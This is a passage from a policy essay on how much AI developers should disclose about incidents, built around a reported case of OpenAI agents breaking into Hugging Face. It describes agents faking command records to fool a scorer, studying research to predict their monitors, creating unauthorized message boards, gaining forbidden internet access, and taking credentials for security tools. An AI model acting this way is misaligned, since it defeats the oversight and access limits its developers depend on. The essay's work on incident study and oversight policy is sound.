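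The overlap between commercial secrecy and safety lasts longer for details about monitoring. OpenAI disclosed that it had mainly monitored the written reasoning of agents its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to agents used in research. It said its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also published a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious misbehavior. Another developer could adopt that goal without knowing the rules OpenAI's monitors use to recognize misbehavior.

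If OpenAI published its monitoring rules, human attackers and AI agents could try to avoid triggering them. The agents in this incident had studied a public paper to predict how the scorer would catch them, and in at least 96 of the transcripts they ran small tests in which they faked the record of a command. A later model could study published rules in the same way. This is a good reason to withhold the rules even if every rival already knows them.

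Other developers can use the general advice in OpenAI's list of fixes, such as running risky agents in separate virtual machines with two independent barriers to the internet. The exact settings of those barriers would be more useful to someone trying to get through them than to other developers.

### The case for broad protection

A developer could argue that it is unrealistic to separate harmless lessons from valuable secrets in every report. A truthful explanation of why an agent misbehaved often involves its training, and a rival's engineers may learn something from a detail that looks harmless to an official, such as a number in the agent's name that may reveal a budget.

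Rivals would also benefit without paying for the investigation. Anthropic and Meta, whose models had also hacked real systems during testing, had an immediate use for OpenAI's findings. OpenAI says it used its latest research techniques to search millions of records from training and testing. METR's six-day study alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

Companies might do less research on new training methods if they had to give the results to competitors. That is a strong reason to keep the methods secret, but a weak reason to keep the facts of an incident secret. OpenAI had to find out what its agents had done, because they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and gained access to 956 stored secrets, some of them credentials for its security monitoring tools. It would have investigated even if it had to share the findings. OpenAI also wrote that it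 was publishing its lessons to help the rest of the industry, which suggests that it thought it could share them without serious harm to its business.

Developers may also become less open with officials if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper. Nobody seems to have measured this among AI developers, but the investigation offers some evidence for it. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted, unpublished transcripts, invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data, and let them question its researchers. It would probably have given them less access if METR had been free to publish everything.

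METR's investigators had a similar worry. They wrote that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but a regulator that depends on voluntary reports may feel the same pressure as investigators who depend on a company's cooperation.

Some evidence, however, suggests that publicity does not always stop companies from disclosing incidents. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the weeks after OpenAI's. Hugging Face published a detailed account, including lines of code, within two weeks of announcing the break-in. But Hugging Face was the victim and had less reason to fear blame, so its openness is a poor guide to how a developer responsible for an attack would behave.

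The argument about candor is a better reason to keep raw transcripts and interviews private than to keep a whole report secret. It is weaker for required reports than for voluntary ones.

### The case against broad protection

The detail a company most wants to withhold is often the cause of the incident. Examples include Tesla's hidden crash narratives and the training of OpenAI's internal model. A public report that gives the date, the damage and a list of improvements may look complete but leave other developers unable to tell whether their own models have the same problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that AI developers can use collected reports to analyze root causes and prevent similar incidents.

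A single company may mistake a common failure for an unlucky accident, and reports from several companies make the pattern easier to recognize. According to METR, OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol had been creating unauthorized message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies had done something similar. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but METR's agreement with the company did not allow it to examine whether the behavior fit a broader pattern.

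Broad protection also makes it easy for a company to present damage to its reputation as competitive harm. If the decision not to stop the test in June were disclosed, a rival might mention it in a sales pitch, so OpenAI could honestly predict that disclosure would help competitors. If that counts as competitive harm, developers can use the same argument to hide almost any serious failure.

Officials would struggle to check confidentiality claims. If a developer sent a government 1,300 transcripts and marked them all as confidential, someone would have to decide which passages deserved protection. METR's three specialist investigators could not read that much material in six days, even with many AI agents helping them. An official without their expertise may accept the company's labels unchecked. The problem would be smaller if developers sent a short factual account separately from the supporting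 records, because officials could then review the account word by word and leave the records sealed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgments. Cotra was one of the METR investigators but was expressing personal views. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Regulators in an established industry can often check a confidential report against an accepted standard, but AI researchers are still arguing over what the standard should be and need to see the evidence to do so.

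### Is it dangerous to help competitors?

Developers sometimes have a safety reason for keeping commercial secrets from one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had a right to redact non-public information, similar to a trade secret claim, although the assessment was not an incident report and METR did not write it for a government. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

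A company could give that explanation for purely commercial reasons, to keep its rivals from catching up. But Cotra notes that many researchers and industry leaders now think AI development should slow down because humans might lose control of AI systems. If they are right, publishing a technique that speeds up every developer could be dangerous. The same concern applies to the Hugging Face incident, where a full account of how OpenAI made its internal model so persistent might help others build equally persistent agents before learning to contain them.

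Officials should take this argument seriously but not accept it automatically, because almost any valuable secret about building AI could speed up a competitor. A developer that relies on it should explain which dangerous ability the information would help others acquire, and why they could not easily acquire it anyway. It should also be willing to show the information to regulators and evaluators that do not build models, since a refusal would probably mean that its main concern is not the speed of AI development.

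Secrecy of this kind limits outside review even when the reason for it is sincere. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

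### Who could see what the public cannot?

Trade secrets and security secrets need to be kept from different people. A developer's training method should normally be kept from rival developers, but a regulator or university researcher could study it without competing. A rival may be among the first who need to know about a software flaw, because it may run the same software. The developer can warn the rival privately and keep the flaw from the public until everyone has had time to fix it. A single label such as "confidential business information" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of secret.

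Several arrangements already let outsiders see information that is not published. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see more than the public does and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

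Outside review of unredacted reports can change what the public learns. In August Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models. After reading the private version and other internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version. An outside check on redactions is useful because the company would otherwise be the only judge of whether they were misleading.

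A developer can share information this way without losing its trade secret, because it can control who sees the material and what they may publish. However, the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI decided which questions METR could investigate, and either company could decline to invite outsiders next time. A government could instead set terms that protect a developer's training method without letting the developer decide whether anyone may examine it.

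*The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), by the legal scholars Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski, makes a similar proposal for medicines. It argues that the FDA could give researchers much more of its confidential clinical trial data, with limits on how they may use it. For AI incidents, an agency could let approved researchers study transcripts in a secure room and forbid them to use the material to build competing models. The agency would need legal authority separate from FOIA to do this. Such access would be useful in the dispute over why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because a second team could test METR's explanation against the same records.

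Developers also need a way to warn one another quickly, and the warning could be very short. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. OpenAI could have privately warned other developers that agents were communicating through a shared software service, and advised anyone running a similar service to check it. This would not have revealed OpenAI's training methods or the flaws its agents had used. But OpenAI would first have had to recognize the warning's importance, and the people in charge of its incident response had still not done so in early July.
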